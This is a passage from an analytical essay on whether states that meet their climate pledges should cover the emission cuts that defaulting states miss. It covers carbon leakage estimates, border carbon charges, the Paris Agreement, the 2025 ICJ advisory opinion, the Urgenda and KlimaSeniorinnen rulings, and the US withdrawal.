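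Settling the debt in the next agreement may be the most workable method. Miller discusses calculating equal sacrifice from a past year, such as 1990, so that states that have since cut their emissions get credit and states whose emissions have grown face higher costs. He warns that this would be difficult because it requires estimating what cuts would have cost each country at the time. The calculation is easy in the ten-state example. If the next task is again 100 units, each defaulter owes its new 10 units plus 10 in arrears, and each willing state owes 10 minus the 4.3 extra units it has already cut. The three defaulters then cut 60 units and the seven willing states cut 40, which settles the debt without any additional warming.

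A state that refused to cut 10 units is not very likely to agree to 20. A new government might be ready to resume its ordinary share but walk away if it also had to make up the cuts it missed. Kugelberg and Stemplowska allow that pursuing compensation may not be the best course, even where defaulters owe it. The seven states could reasonably write off their $30 billion to get a large emitter back.

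But they could write off only what the defaulters owe *them*. If the seven had reached their ceilings and left 9 units uncut, the people harmed by the resulting warming would have their own claims against the defaulters. If a defaulter will not pay everyone, those claims should probably come first, because a flooded family in Bangladesh needs the money more than the German treasury does.

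## Whether extra cuts by willing states reduce total emissions

A willing state that bills a defaulter for 4.3 extra units of cuts assumes that those cuts lowered the world's emissions by 4.3 units. The reduction may have been smaller because of carbon leakage. At a leakage rate of 20%, a state's cut of 10 units causes emissions elsewhere to rise by 2. At 100%, taking up the slack would not reduce total emissions, and it is hard to see how a state could have a duty to do it.

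Hohl and Roser considered this objection in 2011, alongside the one about unfairness. They replied that it lacked empirical support, and that even with such support, willing states could still take up the slack in other ways. Economists have studied leakage a good deal since then, so the claim that empirical support is lacking needs checking.

### Why emissions rise elsewhere

When Germany burns less oil and coal, the world price falls slightly and buyers in other countries burn more. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, derive a formula for this effect. In simpler notation it is:

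leakage rate = (1 − θ) × D ÷ (S + (1 − θ) × D)

Here θ is the cutting states' share of world emissions. D is the percentage by which fuel demand changes when the price changes by 1%, and S is the same figure for supply. If D is 0.5 and S is 1, seven states with 70% of world emissions would lose 13% of their cuts to increased fuel use elsewhere. A single state with 10% would lose 31%, because more buyers outside it could use the cheaper fuel.

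If sellers do not respond to price, S is zero and the formula gives 100%. Sinn (2023), in *Fossil fuel reductions in one place offset elsewhere*, warns that nobody knows how OPEC and other suppliers will react when green countries buy less. They might sell less because their most expensive sites stop being profitable. But they might sell as much as before, or more, because they expect demand to fall further or need the income. Other countries could then burn everything the green ones save. This seems a bigger worry in the short run, when the wells already exist, than over decades, when companies can decide whether to drill new ones.

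Leakage also occurs when industry moves. A carbon price makes a willing state's steel more expensive, so customers may buy from a defaulter, or the steelmaker may build its next plant there. World emissions rise only if the country that gains the production lets its own total rise. If the plant went to a state that kept to a binding limit, that state would have to cut other emissions. Pirlot argues more generally in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law* that the international climate regime helps determine whether leakage is a threat.

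Finally, a government may cut less because another is cutting more. In the standard model, a further cut is worth less to a country the more the world has already cut, so when one country cuts more, the others' best response is to cut less. Schwerhoff and colleagues calculate that the others withdraw b ÷ (b + c) units for every unit the leader adds, where b measures how fast the value of further cuts declines and c how fast their cost rises. If c is four times b, the others withdraw a fifth of a unit. In the earlier example, every unit was worth $0.5 billion to each state no matter how much the others cut, so b was zero and no state had a reason to cut less. The three defaulters also had no cuts to withdraw. This kind of free-riding is more likely among the willing states, or in a defaulter that was about to start cutting.

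### What economists have found

*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Twenty-five of them used economic models to calculate comparable leakage rates, which ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions elsewhere fell too. Some of the spread comes from the choice of model, since models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower ones.

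The estimated leakage rate was also nearly 5 points lower for every additional 10% of world emissions the scheme covered. Chen and colleagues cite a calculation by Paroussos and colleagues that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's effort. Taken at face value, the first estimate implies that the leakage rate would be about 24 points higher if two of ten states with equal emissions acted than if seven did. Each willing state's cuts would therefore reduce total emissions by less when it had more of the other states' missing cuts to make up.

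Studies of what companies actually did are more reassuring about trade. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three such studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. One likely reason is that the European Union gave vulnerable industries many free permits during most of the years studied. However, companies in China's pilot schemes shifted investment to places without a carbon price, even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne. These studies also cannot measure leakage across a whole economy, because they compare regulated companies with unregulated ones, and a change such as a fall in the world fuel price affects both.

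Larch and Wanner (2022), in *The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement*, used a model of world trade to estimate how much of other countries' emission cuts one country's withdrawal would cancel. According to a summary from the Berlin School of Economics, a US withdrawal would raise US emissions by 9.5%, which would cancel almost a tenth of the cuts made by the rest of the world. A Chinese withdrawal would cancel almost 14%.

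Leakage rates above 100% are possible in theory. TU Dresden (2025) describes a model by Bolz, Naumann and Richter in which small differences between countries' carbon taxes reduce world emissions, but large differences push so much production abroad that world emissions rise. A state that cuts far more than its share may create a large difference. However, the highest rate among the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues compared was 90%, and most were far lower.

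### The ten states with leakage

If 20% of each extra cut leaks, one extra unit of cuts lowers world emissions by 0.8 units. Closing a gap of 30 units then takes 37.5 units of extra cuts (30 divided by 0.8), or about 5.4 for each of the seven willing states. The table gives the result for other leakage rates.

| Leakage rate | Extra cuts needed to close a gap of 30 | Extra cuts by each willing state |
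|---|---|---|
| −8% | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| 0% | 30 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 37.5 | 5.4 |
| 27% | 41.1 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 60 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 300 | 42.9 |

These figures assume that the first 70 units did not leak. If they also leaked at 20%, they lowered emissions by only 56 units. The gap is then 44 units, and each willing state has to cut 7.9 extra units to close it.

Leakage of 20% makes each useful unit a quarter more expensive. The willing states may therefore reach the limit of what they can be morally required to do before they take up all the slack, but their extra cuts still do good up to that limit. With the ceilings assumed earlier, the seven states could cut 21 extra units between them, which would lower total emissions by 16.8 units. If leakage were 90%, a state would have to pay for ten units to get the benefit of one, and the money would almost certainly do more good elsewhere. Hohl and Roser's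 first reply therefore still holds in a weaker form, because there is now an empirical case that some leakage occurs, but not that it is large enough to make extra cuts pointless.

Their other reply would become important if leakage turned out to be much higher. For example, a rich state could pay a country with large coal reserves to leave some in the ground. That would push the world price up instead of down, though other mines would then sell a little more. The state could also pay for research.

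### How extra cuts could multiply

A leader's cuts may also prompt other countries to cut more. Schwerhoff and colleagues describe six ways this can happen. New technology spreads to other countries, and governments can copy laws that worked. The leader's experience shows what cuts cost, which encourages cautious governments. The leader's willingness to pay for cuts signals that it thinks they are worthwhile. Other governments may want to return the favour, or may imitate the leader because cutting emissions has come to seem normal.

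The best evidence that extra cuts by willing states reduce total emissions comes from technology. Companies usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, so a subsidy in one country can lower the price everywhere. *Unilateral Action on Climate Change and the Moral Obligation to Take Leadership* (Steel, Cripps and colleagues, 2024) reports that solar electricity has become more than 10,000 times cheaper since the mid-1950s, as the United States, Germany, China and others expanded production. Solar, wind and battery costs have fallen by about 10% a year for decades, while fossil fuel prices have not trended downward over 140 years.

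Some of this progress would probably have happened without subsidies. Government efforts to promote new technology can also fail or benefit fossil fuel production. In 1990 California required 5% of the cars sold in the state by 2001 to be zero-emission vehicles, and it missed the target. Government subsidies also helped make hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas from rock, cheap enough to spread.

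Steel and colleagues also cite a model by Barrett in which China and the European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reach net zero by 2050 and no other country has a net-zero policy. Warming reaches around 7°C if clean technology does not spread, but peaks below 3°C if it does. The scenario is deliberately unrealistic, and the exact temperatures matter less than the size of the difference.

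This evidence weakens the standard model of free-riding, which assumes that one country's cuts do not affect the cost of cuts in other countries. That assumption is false for solar panels. Steel and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Grafström and Poudineh, which found no sign that governments relax their own efforts when other countries support renewable energy. But the reply applies only to cuts that make clean technology cheaper or better. Closing a steelworks, for example, does not lower other countries' costs.

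So a willing state should care about how it makes its extra cuts as well as how large they are. The OECD paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* supports this with data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Carbon taxes and emissions trading raised the emissions embodied in a country's imports, while support for technology tended to reduce them. A state that puts its extra effort into immature technology also does some of what Caney calls changing the incentives.

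Leading can even be in a state's own interest, but only under strict conditions. In the model that Schwerhoff and colleagues use, a self-interested leader keeps cutting until the cost of cutting one more unit equals the value of a one-unit cut to the leader multiplied by 1 + r, where r is the number of units that others cut in response. In the earlier example, where a unit costs a state twice what it gets back, each unit would have to prompt another unit elsewhere (r = 1) before a selfish state would lead. A moral case for leading needs much less, because a cut still does some good even if others undo a fifth of it (r = −0.2).

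Nobody has measured r for all the reactions together. Schwerhoff and colleagues think the positive reactions may well outweigh leakage, but they admit that most of the effects are hard to quantify. In Melnick's model, governments learn from one another's policies, and their efforts rise together when their belief in the economic benefits of green policy outweighs the risk that an expensive policy will fail. A leading state that visibly wasted its money might therefore discourage others.

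The likely effect also depends on which country leads. Schwerhoff and colleagues expect a larger effect if the country is good at developing technology or policy, has credibility abroad, and has an economy similar to those of the largest emitters. A small country can also influence others by showing them what a strict policy costs.

### Maltais's case for going first

Few states will lead if they have to wait for proof that others will follow. In *Failing international climate politics and the fairness of going first*, Maltais argues against waiting, partly by comparing climate change with damage to the ozone layer, which states dealt with much more successfully. A few countries and companies caused most of that damage, the heaviest polluters were among those who stood to suffer, and cheap substitutes for the harmful chemicals soon became available. The United States expected to gain so much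 from acting that it had good reason to lead. His later chapter, *A Climate of Disorder* (2016), lists the lack of such a natural leader among six obstacles to climate cooperation. He thinks the obstacle powerful states can do most about soon is the cost and uncertainty of clean technology.

Going first is expensive. Maltais cites a 2009 modelling study by Calvin and colleagues in which OECD countries start cutting emissions in 2012, Brazil, Russia, India and China join in 2031, and everyone else joins in 2051. The OECD countries pay about $200 billion in 2016, twice what they would pay if all countries started together. In 2051 they pay just under $800 billion, compared with $500 billion if all had started together.

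Maltais denies that this is unfair. He treats the early steps as a start-up cost, which is separate from the cost of a working climate regime, just as setting up a tax system is separate from paying taxes. He assigns this cost first to the highly developed members of the G20, which rank highest on responsibility and capacity. On his view, a state that pays its part of the start-up cost is doing its fair share of a larger task rather than taking up slack.

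A critic could answer that poor conditions for cooperation are nothing more than states' own refusals to cooperate, so the start-up cost is slack under another name. Maltais replies that people accept similar burdens at home. Citizens submit to political institutions that would be unnecessary if everyone did their part unprompted, and anyone who rejects that reasoning is close to anarchism. (He admits that he has not refuted anarchism.)

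His argument does show that a fair share can include the cost of getting others to join. But the original problem returns if one of the leading states refuses to pay its share. Suppose five rich states should each pay $40 billion in start-up costs, and the United States pays nothing. The other four again have to decide whether to cover the missing $40 billion, a question Maltais explicitly leaves open.

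Steel and colleagues also think he says too little about why others would follow. In their view, a state has a duty to lead only if there is a plausible way for its cuts to get other states to follow and the cuts do not have severe costs. The duty gets stronger as the state's influence grows. If China, the United States and the European Union all banned sales of new petrol and diesel cars after 2035, manufacturers everywhere would have to change what they make, but a ban by Norway alone would not have that effect. Without such influence, a state may still have a duty to cut its emissions, but it would be a mistake to call this leadership.

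### Border charges and conditional promises

A willing state could also put some of its effort into pressing the defaulters directly. Since early 2026, certain polluting goods exported to the European Union have faced a carbon charge at the border, unless their country of origin prices carbon. The charge removes part of the advantage of producing abroad. It also gives a foreign government a reason to introduce its own carbon price, since it would then keep the revenue.

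*How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), a news release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), lists Canada, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as likely candidates to do this. If they did, the world would avoid 73% more carbon dioxide than if the European Union applied its policy alone. That figure comes from a model, but Brazil and Turkey are already responding with their own carbon prices, according to the study's lead author, Timothé Beaufils, in Crisis Response Journal's *The ripple effect*.

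In the studies that Chen and colleagues compared, border charges lowered the estimated leakage rate by about 8 percentage points. If the seven willing states introduced such a charge and leakage fell from 20% to 12%, each would have to cut 4.9 extra units instead of 5.4. If the charge also persuaded one defaulter to cut its 10 units, each willing state's extra cut would drop to about 3.2 units. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether a defaulter joins, which is the hardest part to predict.

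Border charges affect only what a defaulter exports to the willing states, so they put little pressure on a country that burns its coal to power its own homes. In the model by Bolz, Naumann and Richter, a border charge prevents leakage but increases global inequality and income losses. Willing states could reduce this problem by exempting the poorest exporters or giving them the revenue.

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries pass laws binding them to make cuts once other countries have passed matching laws. In the paper's example, country A offers to cut 1 billion tonnes of carbon for every 2 billion cut worldwide, up to 10 billion a year. Countries B, C and D each offer 8 billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. Together the offers come to 34 billion, which meets every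 condition, so all four countries are bound without signing a treaty.

But if C repeals its law, the remaining offers add up to only 26 billion, and B and D no longer owe anything. A then has no other state's cuts to match, so it owes nothing either. States that made their whole fair share conditional in this way could end up cutting nothing.

It is therefore better to leave the fair share out of the condition, as with the pledges for 2020. Each of the seven willing states could bind itself to cut 5.4 extra units if the other six did the same. With 20% leakage, if each state cut one extra unit, each would pay $1 billion and gain $2.8 billion in benefits. A binding law would also remove the temptation to break the pact while the others kept it, at least in countries where courts can enforce the law.

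There is still little evidence that this would work. Heitzig and colleagues tested the scheme with computer agents that learn by trial and error. In a simple game, the agents did significantly better with conditional offers than without negotiations, but they did not reach the best stable outcome. Results were mixed in a more detailed model of the climate and the economy. Heitzig and colleagues concede that countries that already act unconditionally may be at a disadvantage, because they have less left to offer.

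A willing state can partly get around this by offering something other than cuts, since the proposed laws can also cover tariffs and payments. It could promise to lower its border charge for any defaulter that cuts its 10 units, or to help pay for the cuts. An offer that every defaulter turns down costs the willing state almost nothing, but it also does almost nothing to reduce emissions. If the three defaulters hold out for ten years, nearly all the emission reductions in that time will come from cuts that the willing states made without waiting for them.

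## What the Paris Agreement and the courts require when pledges fall short

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government choose its own emissions target. States make their pledges in a repeating cycle, and no step in the cycle transfers one state's missing cuts to another. Courts have since had to decide how much freedom this leaves a government. The most important ruling is the *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), which the main court of the United Nations issued in July of that year. Judges in the Netherlands and at the European Court of Human Rights have also had to answer some of the excuses that philosophers discuss, including that other countries are not doing their part.

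### The pledge cycle

Under Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a *nationally determined contribution* (NDC), which is the climate pledge it sets for itself. It must also pursue domestic measures with the aim of achieving that pledge. Article 4.2 does not specify how large the pledge should be.

Under Article 4.3, each party's new NDC "will" go further than its current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances. Some governments have argued that this is only an exhortation, because Article 4.2 instead uses "shall", the usual word for a binding duty. The treaty contains no formula for how ambitious an NDC must be, and an NDC needs no one's approval to count.

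Parties submit a new NDC every five years. Two years before each round, they hold the global stocktake required by Article 14, which assesses their *collective* progress. The first, in 2023, found that they were not on track. It also found that keeping to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting world emissions by 43% from their 2019 level by 2030 and by 60% by 2035. The stocktake has to inform the next NDCs, but it does not divide these cuts among states. In the ten-state example, a stocktake would show that the pledges add up to 70 of the 100 units, without requiring any state to supply the other 30.

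Article 15 sets up a compliance committee of experts, which has to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Under rules the parties adopted in 2018, it can open a case when a state submits no NDC at all, but it does not review what an NDC contains. Article 28 also allows a state to leave. The state may give notice once three years have passed since the agreement entered into force for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The article has no rule about what happens to the cuts in the departing state's NDC.

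The Kyoto Protocol did not pass missing cuts on to other states either, so the self-set pledges are not the only reason why nobody inherits them. The protocol gave 37 developed states and the European Union binding targets, which averaged 5% below 1990 emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. Under its compliance rules, a state that missed its target had to make up the difference in the next period and cut a further 30% of that difference as a penalty. A state that fell 10 units short would therefore have to cut an extra 13 later, on top of its new target. This is close to the arrears arrangement described earlier, with a penalty added. It predictably failed, because Canada was far above its target and withdrew before the penalty could apply, and the parties have set no Kyoto targets for the years after 2020.

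Fixed targets had the advantage of showing who had caused the slack, because anyone could subtract what a state delivered from what it owed. The official record under the Paris Agreement cannot show this, because a state that pledges 2 units and delivers them has kept its pledge even if it owed more.

### Conditional pledges and the rule of progression

Many developing countries divide their NDC into an unconditional part, which they promise to deliver with their own resources, and a conditional part, which depends on help from abroad. In its 2022 NDC, Indonesia promised to keep emissions in 2030 about 32% below their projected level, or 43% below it with international support. The condition is usually money or technology, whereas the conditional pledges for 2020 depended on matching cuts by other countries. A condition of money or technology is easier to defend. A poor state whose fair share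 is 6 units of cuts can promise those unconditionally and offer another 4 to whoever will pay for them, without holding back anything it owes.

Developed countries must provide climate finance under Article 9, but the treaty does not set an amount for each of them. If one stops paying, some cuts that other countries pledged on condition of receiving finance may never happen, even though those countries have broken no promise. Another rich state can take up the resulting slack by paying instead. This may be the simplest way to take up slack under the agreement, because the recipient has already publicly said it would make the cuts if funded, though many NDCs are vague about the cost.

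The stocktake could also lead willing states to do more. When the seven states in the example prepare their next NDCs, they have an official figure for the shortfall and are supposed to take it into account. A minister who wants to raise the national cut from 10 units to 14 can cite this figure when arguing with opponents in the cabinet. But a minister who wants to do as little as possible can pledge 10.1 units, which is technically a progression, and blame the shortfall on the other three states.

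The rule of progression may even discourage a state from *pledging* to take up the slack. If it pledges 14 units to cover for a defaulter, its next NDC should go beyond 14, even if the defaulter has since returned and is cutting its full 10 units. A cautious government might prefer to pledge 10 and deliver 14, since the agreement allows states to exceed their NDCs. But other governments would not know about the extra effort when choosing their own pledges, so it would do less to encourage them. The problem is smaller in practice, because every state's emissions have to keep falling towards zero anyway.

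### The advisory opinion of July 2025

The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), a record number of states and organisations took part. Other courts treat an advisory opinion as an authoritative account of the law, although it does not bind governments as a judgment binds the parties to a lawsuit.

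The court rejected some governments' argument that they alone decide what goes into an NDC. The judges read the "will" in Article 4.3 as prescriptive, and they pointed out that the treaty's rules on transparency and accounting would be meaningless if parties could pledge whatever they liked. They concluded that each NDC must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal, and that all NDCs, "when taken together", must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They regard 1.5°C as the primary goal because the parties have repeatedly endorsed it since 2021.

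The test for an individual state is *due diligence*, the care one can expect of a government in its position. The court calls this standard stringent because the threat is so serious, and each party has to do "its utmost" to ensure that its NDC reflects its highest possible ambition. What this requires depends on the state's past emissions, level of development and circumstances, so a pledge acceptable from Bangladesh could be unlawful from Germany. The standard also rises as a country grows richer. A state must make its best efforts to carry out its NDC, but it doesn't have to succeed. A government that passed suitable laws and enforced them would not be in breach just because an unusually cold winter pushed emissions above its target.

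Each state is responsible for its own breaches. Governments had objected that responsibility could not be divided this way for climate change, because so many countries cause it together. The judges replied that scientists can determine each state's contribution to world emissions, and that a claimant can pursue one responsible state without pursuing the rest. A state that breaches a duty must still fulfill it. If a state submits an inadequate NDC, a court with jurisdiction could order it to adopt a better one. In the example, the three defaulters would still owe their 10 units each.

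A state that withdraws from the Paris Agreement under Article 28 leaves the pledge cycle but still has a duty to cut emissions. Customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states, requires every state to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in doing so. A state outside the climate treaties may satisfy these duties by cooperating as a party would. If it does not cooperate, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply. Earth Negotiations Bulletin links this point to the United States' withdrawal.

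Willing states would also have legal standing to complain, because states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. Recovering their money would be harder. According to the advisory opinion, an uninjured state can demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation, but it cannot claim reparation for itself. If the seven states spent $30 billion on other states' cuts, that money would not obviously count as damage, since they chose to spend it. They could claim reparation for flooding in their own towns, but they would have to prove a sufficiently direct link between the defaulters' conduct and the floods. And the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, which a defaulter has good reason not to do.

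### Whether willing states must cover the shortfall

The court did not say whether a state that has made an adequate pledge must raise it because another state has not. Its phrase "when taken together" can support the view that the state must. If three states pledge nothing and seven pledge 10 units each, the pledges taken together are not capable of delivering the 100 units needed. The condition applies to all NDCs, and the seven can satisfy it by pledging more. *What the ICJ says on nations climate duties* (2025), a column in the Philippine newspaper Manila Bulletin, comes close to this view when it describes states as expected to ensure the collective result.

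Other parts of the opinion give this reading some support. States must take account of other states' situation when they fulfil their duty to prevent harm, and that situation arguably includes other states' failures. The argument becomes stronger when a large emitter withdraws, because its emissions continue but its NDC disappears from the set. Read literally, the condition would then oblige the remaining parties to offset that country's emissions.

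On the narrower reading, a state satisfies the condition by pledging an adequate share of its own, one with which the NDCs *would* add up to the required total if every government did the same. An article in Verfassungsblog, a legal journal and blog, explains that most of the treaties concerned require states to act in a certain way rather than to achieve a certain result. CAUL OER Collective's law textbook *The ICJ’s Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* likewise describes the duty about the collective total as one of stringent due diligence. On this reading, only the three defaulters have acted unlawfully.

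The narrower reading seems better. It fits the court's insistence that each state answers for its own conduct. The broader reading would put seven states in breach because of what three others did. It would also put Bangladesh in breach whenever the world total fell short, although no judge could say how much more Bangladesh should have pledged. With warming about to pass 1.5°C, the broader reading might put every party in breach permanently, and it would then give them little guidance.

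But even on the narrower reading, a state cannot always stop at its fair share. "Highest possible ambition" sounds like a measure of what a state can do, not of its fair share. If it means going up to the ceilings assumed earlier, each of the five middling states has to pledge 13 units instead of 10, and the seven willing states together pledge 91. None of them would be in breach for leaving the remaining 9 uncut. This is close to what Schwenkenbecher recommends, but the legal reasoning is different, because the duty to do one's utmost does not depend on anyone else's default. Default would matter only indirectly. If all ten states were acting, a middling state could argue that 10 units was enough, but that argument is much harder to believe when three states have defaulted.

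A government could answer that Article 4.3 ties ambition to each state's responsibilities, so "highest possible ambition" means the most a state can do within its fair share. The judges did not settle this, and they declined to prescribe exactly what counts as highest possible ambition. The opinion therefore gives a campaigner in Berlin a good argument for extra cuts, but not a specific figure to demand in a lawsuit.

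### The Dutch and Swiss cases

European judges have dealt more directly with governments that pointed to other countries. Until 2011 the Dutch government aimed to cut emissions by 30% from their 1990 level by 2020. It then switched to a European target of 20%, and Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued. In the final appeal, *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25%. The judges based the duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. They took the figure from a scenario that governments had repeatedly endorsed at climate conferences, in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25% to 40%.

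The court rejected the defences that other countries do not do their part and that Dutch emissions are too small to matter. It reasoned that if judges accepted such defences, any country could escape its responsibility by pointing to the others or to its own small share, and that all countries are most likely to contribute if judges reject them. This reason is partly strategic, and it is weaker than it looks, because a Dutch court can deny these defences only to the Dutch government. The ruling would change what other countries do only if their courts ruled the same way.

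The court's other reason applies whether or not other states follow. Every reduction leaves more room in the carbon budget, so "no reduction is negligible". Schwenkenbecher answers the wardrobe example in the same way. The judges also cited the example of several states polluting the same river, where each state is responsible for its own discharge.

The same reasoning limits what the Netherlands owes. The Supreme Court spoke throughout of the country doing "its part", and it ordered only the bottom of the range because it thought judges should step in only where a minimum fair share is clear. The judgment offers no support for ordering a 33% cut on the ground that the United States was cutting too little. *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, a case summary by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, lists the order as implemented.

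In the Swiss case, KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older women, argued that weak climate policy exposed its members to dangerous heat. Switzerland produces roughly a thousandth of the world's emissions, and its government asked how much a single country could do about a global problem. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*, found that the country had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

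The judges applied a fairly easy test when they considered the size of Swiss emissions. The women had to show only that reasonable measures could have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that Swiss action would have prevented it. Almost any serious national policy would seem to pass, since a slightly smaller rise in temperature slightly reduces dangerous heat.

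The court held that what a state must do depends on its own capabilities, not on what other states do or fail to do. Switzerland therefore cannot do less because other states fail to make their cuts. But if those failures are irrelevant, they cannot increase Switzerland's duty either. A lawyer who wanted Switzerland to make up the shortfall would have to argue that the country is rich enough to do more regardless of what other states do.

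Other states' failures may increase what Switzerland owes in a less direct way. The judgment also requires states to set out their remaining carbon budget, or to quantify their future emissions in some equivalent way, and the result depends on when they do the calculation. Imagine the ten states may emit 1,000 more units between them, 100 each, and plan to use half of this in five years. The seven willing states emit 50 each as planned, but the three defaulters emit 90 each, so 380 units are left.

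| Units each state may still emit | Budgets fixed at the start | Remaining 380 units shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each willing state | 50 | 38 |
| Each defaulter | 10 | 38 |

A willing state that recalculates its budget in this way must cut another 12 units because others defaulted. It takes up slack though no one decided that it should, and the defaulters gain 28 units each. The earlier discussion of Shue's argument favoured fixed portions, and the court's rule about other states' omissions seems to favour them too. But a government that asks its scientists for a fair share of the budget remaining today will get the smaller figure.

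Neither of the European judgments guarantees a change in policy. In August 2024 the Swiss government said it already met the judgment's climate requirements, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. Later judges have still focused on a state's own contribution. In 2026 a court in The Hague ruled against the Netherlands in a case about the Caribbean island of Bonaire. It cited the International Court of Justice for the 1.5°C limit, but found that the Netherlands was not making an *equitable* contribution to the worldwide effort, which is a test of fair shares.

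### Less, the same or more

The treaty and the rulings treat a willing state's three options differently.

| When others default, a willing state does | Paris Agreement, on its wording | Advisory opinion | *Urgenda* and *KlimaSeniorinnen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than its fair share | No body can stop it | A breach, unless it really cannot do more | No excuse |
| Exactly its fair share | Permitted, if each NDC improves on the last | Enough on some readings, but doubtful for a state that could do more | Enough |
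| More than its fair share | Encouraged | Arguably required, up to what the state can do | Permitted, but not ordered |

The courts are firmest on the first row, where they agree with Shue and Miller. On the third row, they are closer to Miller than to Stemplowska, since no judge has yet compelled a state to take up the slack. The treaty offers some support for doing so. Under Article 4.4, developed countries "should continue taking the lead", which is consistent with Maltais's case for going first.

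Courts can hold some states to their shares much more easily than others. They have been able to do so with the Netherlands and Switzerland because both countries accept the authority of the courts concerned. The European Convention does not cover the United States, China or India, and Russia ceased to be a party in 2022. Such lawsuits can stop a fairly willing state from slipping to 5 units, but they can do little to compel the states that cause most of the slack.

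When other states fail to make their cuts, the law most clearly requires willing states to negotiate. The advisory opinion obliges states to cooperate on concrete emission targets or on a method for setting each state's contribution. If the existing treaties no longer serve their purpose, the same duty can require new ones. A method for setting contributions could include a rule for missing cuts, such as dividing them among the remaining states by ability to pay and charging the defaulting state for the cost. Governments have argued about the basic shares for more than thirty years without agreeing, so they are unlikely to adopt a rule for missing cuts soon.

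## Who would cover the United States' missing cuts

When the United States left the Paris Agreement, its pledge lapsed and no other state's pledge changed. We can therefore replace the 30 missing units in the ten-state example with rough real quantities, although this takes several steps and a few debatable choices.

President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He had also withdrawn the country in his first term, and President Joe Biden had rejoined the agreement. The UN received the formal notice on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

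By then Trump had also told his government, on 7 January 2026, to leave 66 international organisations and treaties. WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) notes that they include the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that the Paris Agreement builds on. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, no other country has ever announced that it wants to leave the convention. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 27 February 2026, so the country remains a party until 27 February 2027. This second exit could make the shortfall last longer, because only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both.

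The administration also changed policy at home, which affects emissions more directly than leaving a treaty does. Pring (2026) reports in *Strategic Climate Balancing* that a new law phased out many clean energy tax credits and that the Environmental Protection Agency revoked the legal finding behind federal limits on greenhouse gases. Princeton researchers estimated that the rollback would add about 190 million tonnes a year to American emissions by 2030 and 470 million by 2035. The government also cancelled more than $4 billion in climate finance when it left partnerships with South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam. Part of Indonesia's pledge depends on foreign support, so the cancellation may also prevent cuts there.

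### The gap in October 2026

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its latest Emissions Gap Report, *The point of return*, in October 2026. Its outlook is worse than the previous year's. The table combines figures from the report's summary, as reposted by Desdemona Despair, with others from ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate* (2026), UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) and a thread by Rogelj (2026), one of the report's authors.

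| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 if states keep their pledges | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| Warming by 2100 under current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Peak warming on the path used as the 1.5°C benchmark | 1.6°C | 1.7–1.8°C |
| Gap in 2035 between today's pledges and that path | 25 billion tonnes | 16 billion tonnes |

UNEP attributes the worse outlook under pledges to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. The report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, told the Associated Press that the change in US policy will probably add 0.1°C of warming by 2100. Climate Action Tracker, whose data UNEP uses, estimates in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C.

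The country's actual emissions also rose in 2025 as demand for electricity increased and coal power recovered. The increase of 133 million tonnes was far larger than any other country's.

### A lower target or a corrected forecast

The last two rows of the table look like what Caney calls lowering the target. The gap shrank by 9 billion tonnes although nobody made those cuts. Rogelj warns against reading this as progress, since the gap is smaller only because the benchmark is worse.

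UNEP defends the new path by arguing that the old one is no longer possible. The old path required states to start cutting around 2020, and no policy can change what they have emitted since. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, told Argus Media that the goal is still 1.5°C but that the world must now approach it from above. The new path also requires faster cuts, whereas a lowered target usually requires less. World emissions would have to fall by 5.7% a year until 2035, compared with 5.0% a year from 2019 to 2030 under the old benchmark.

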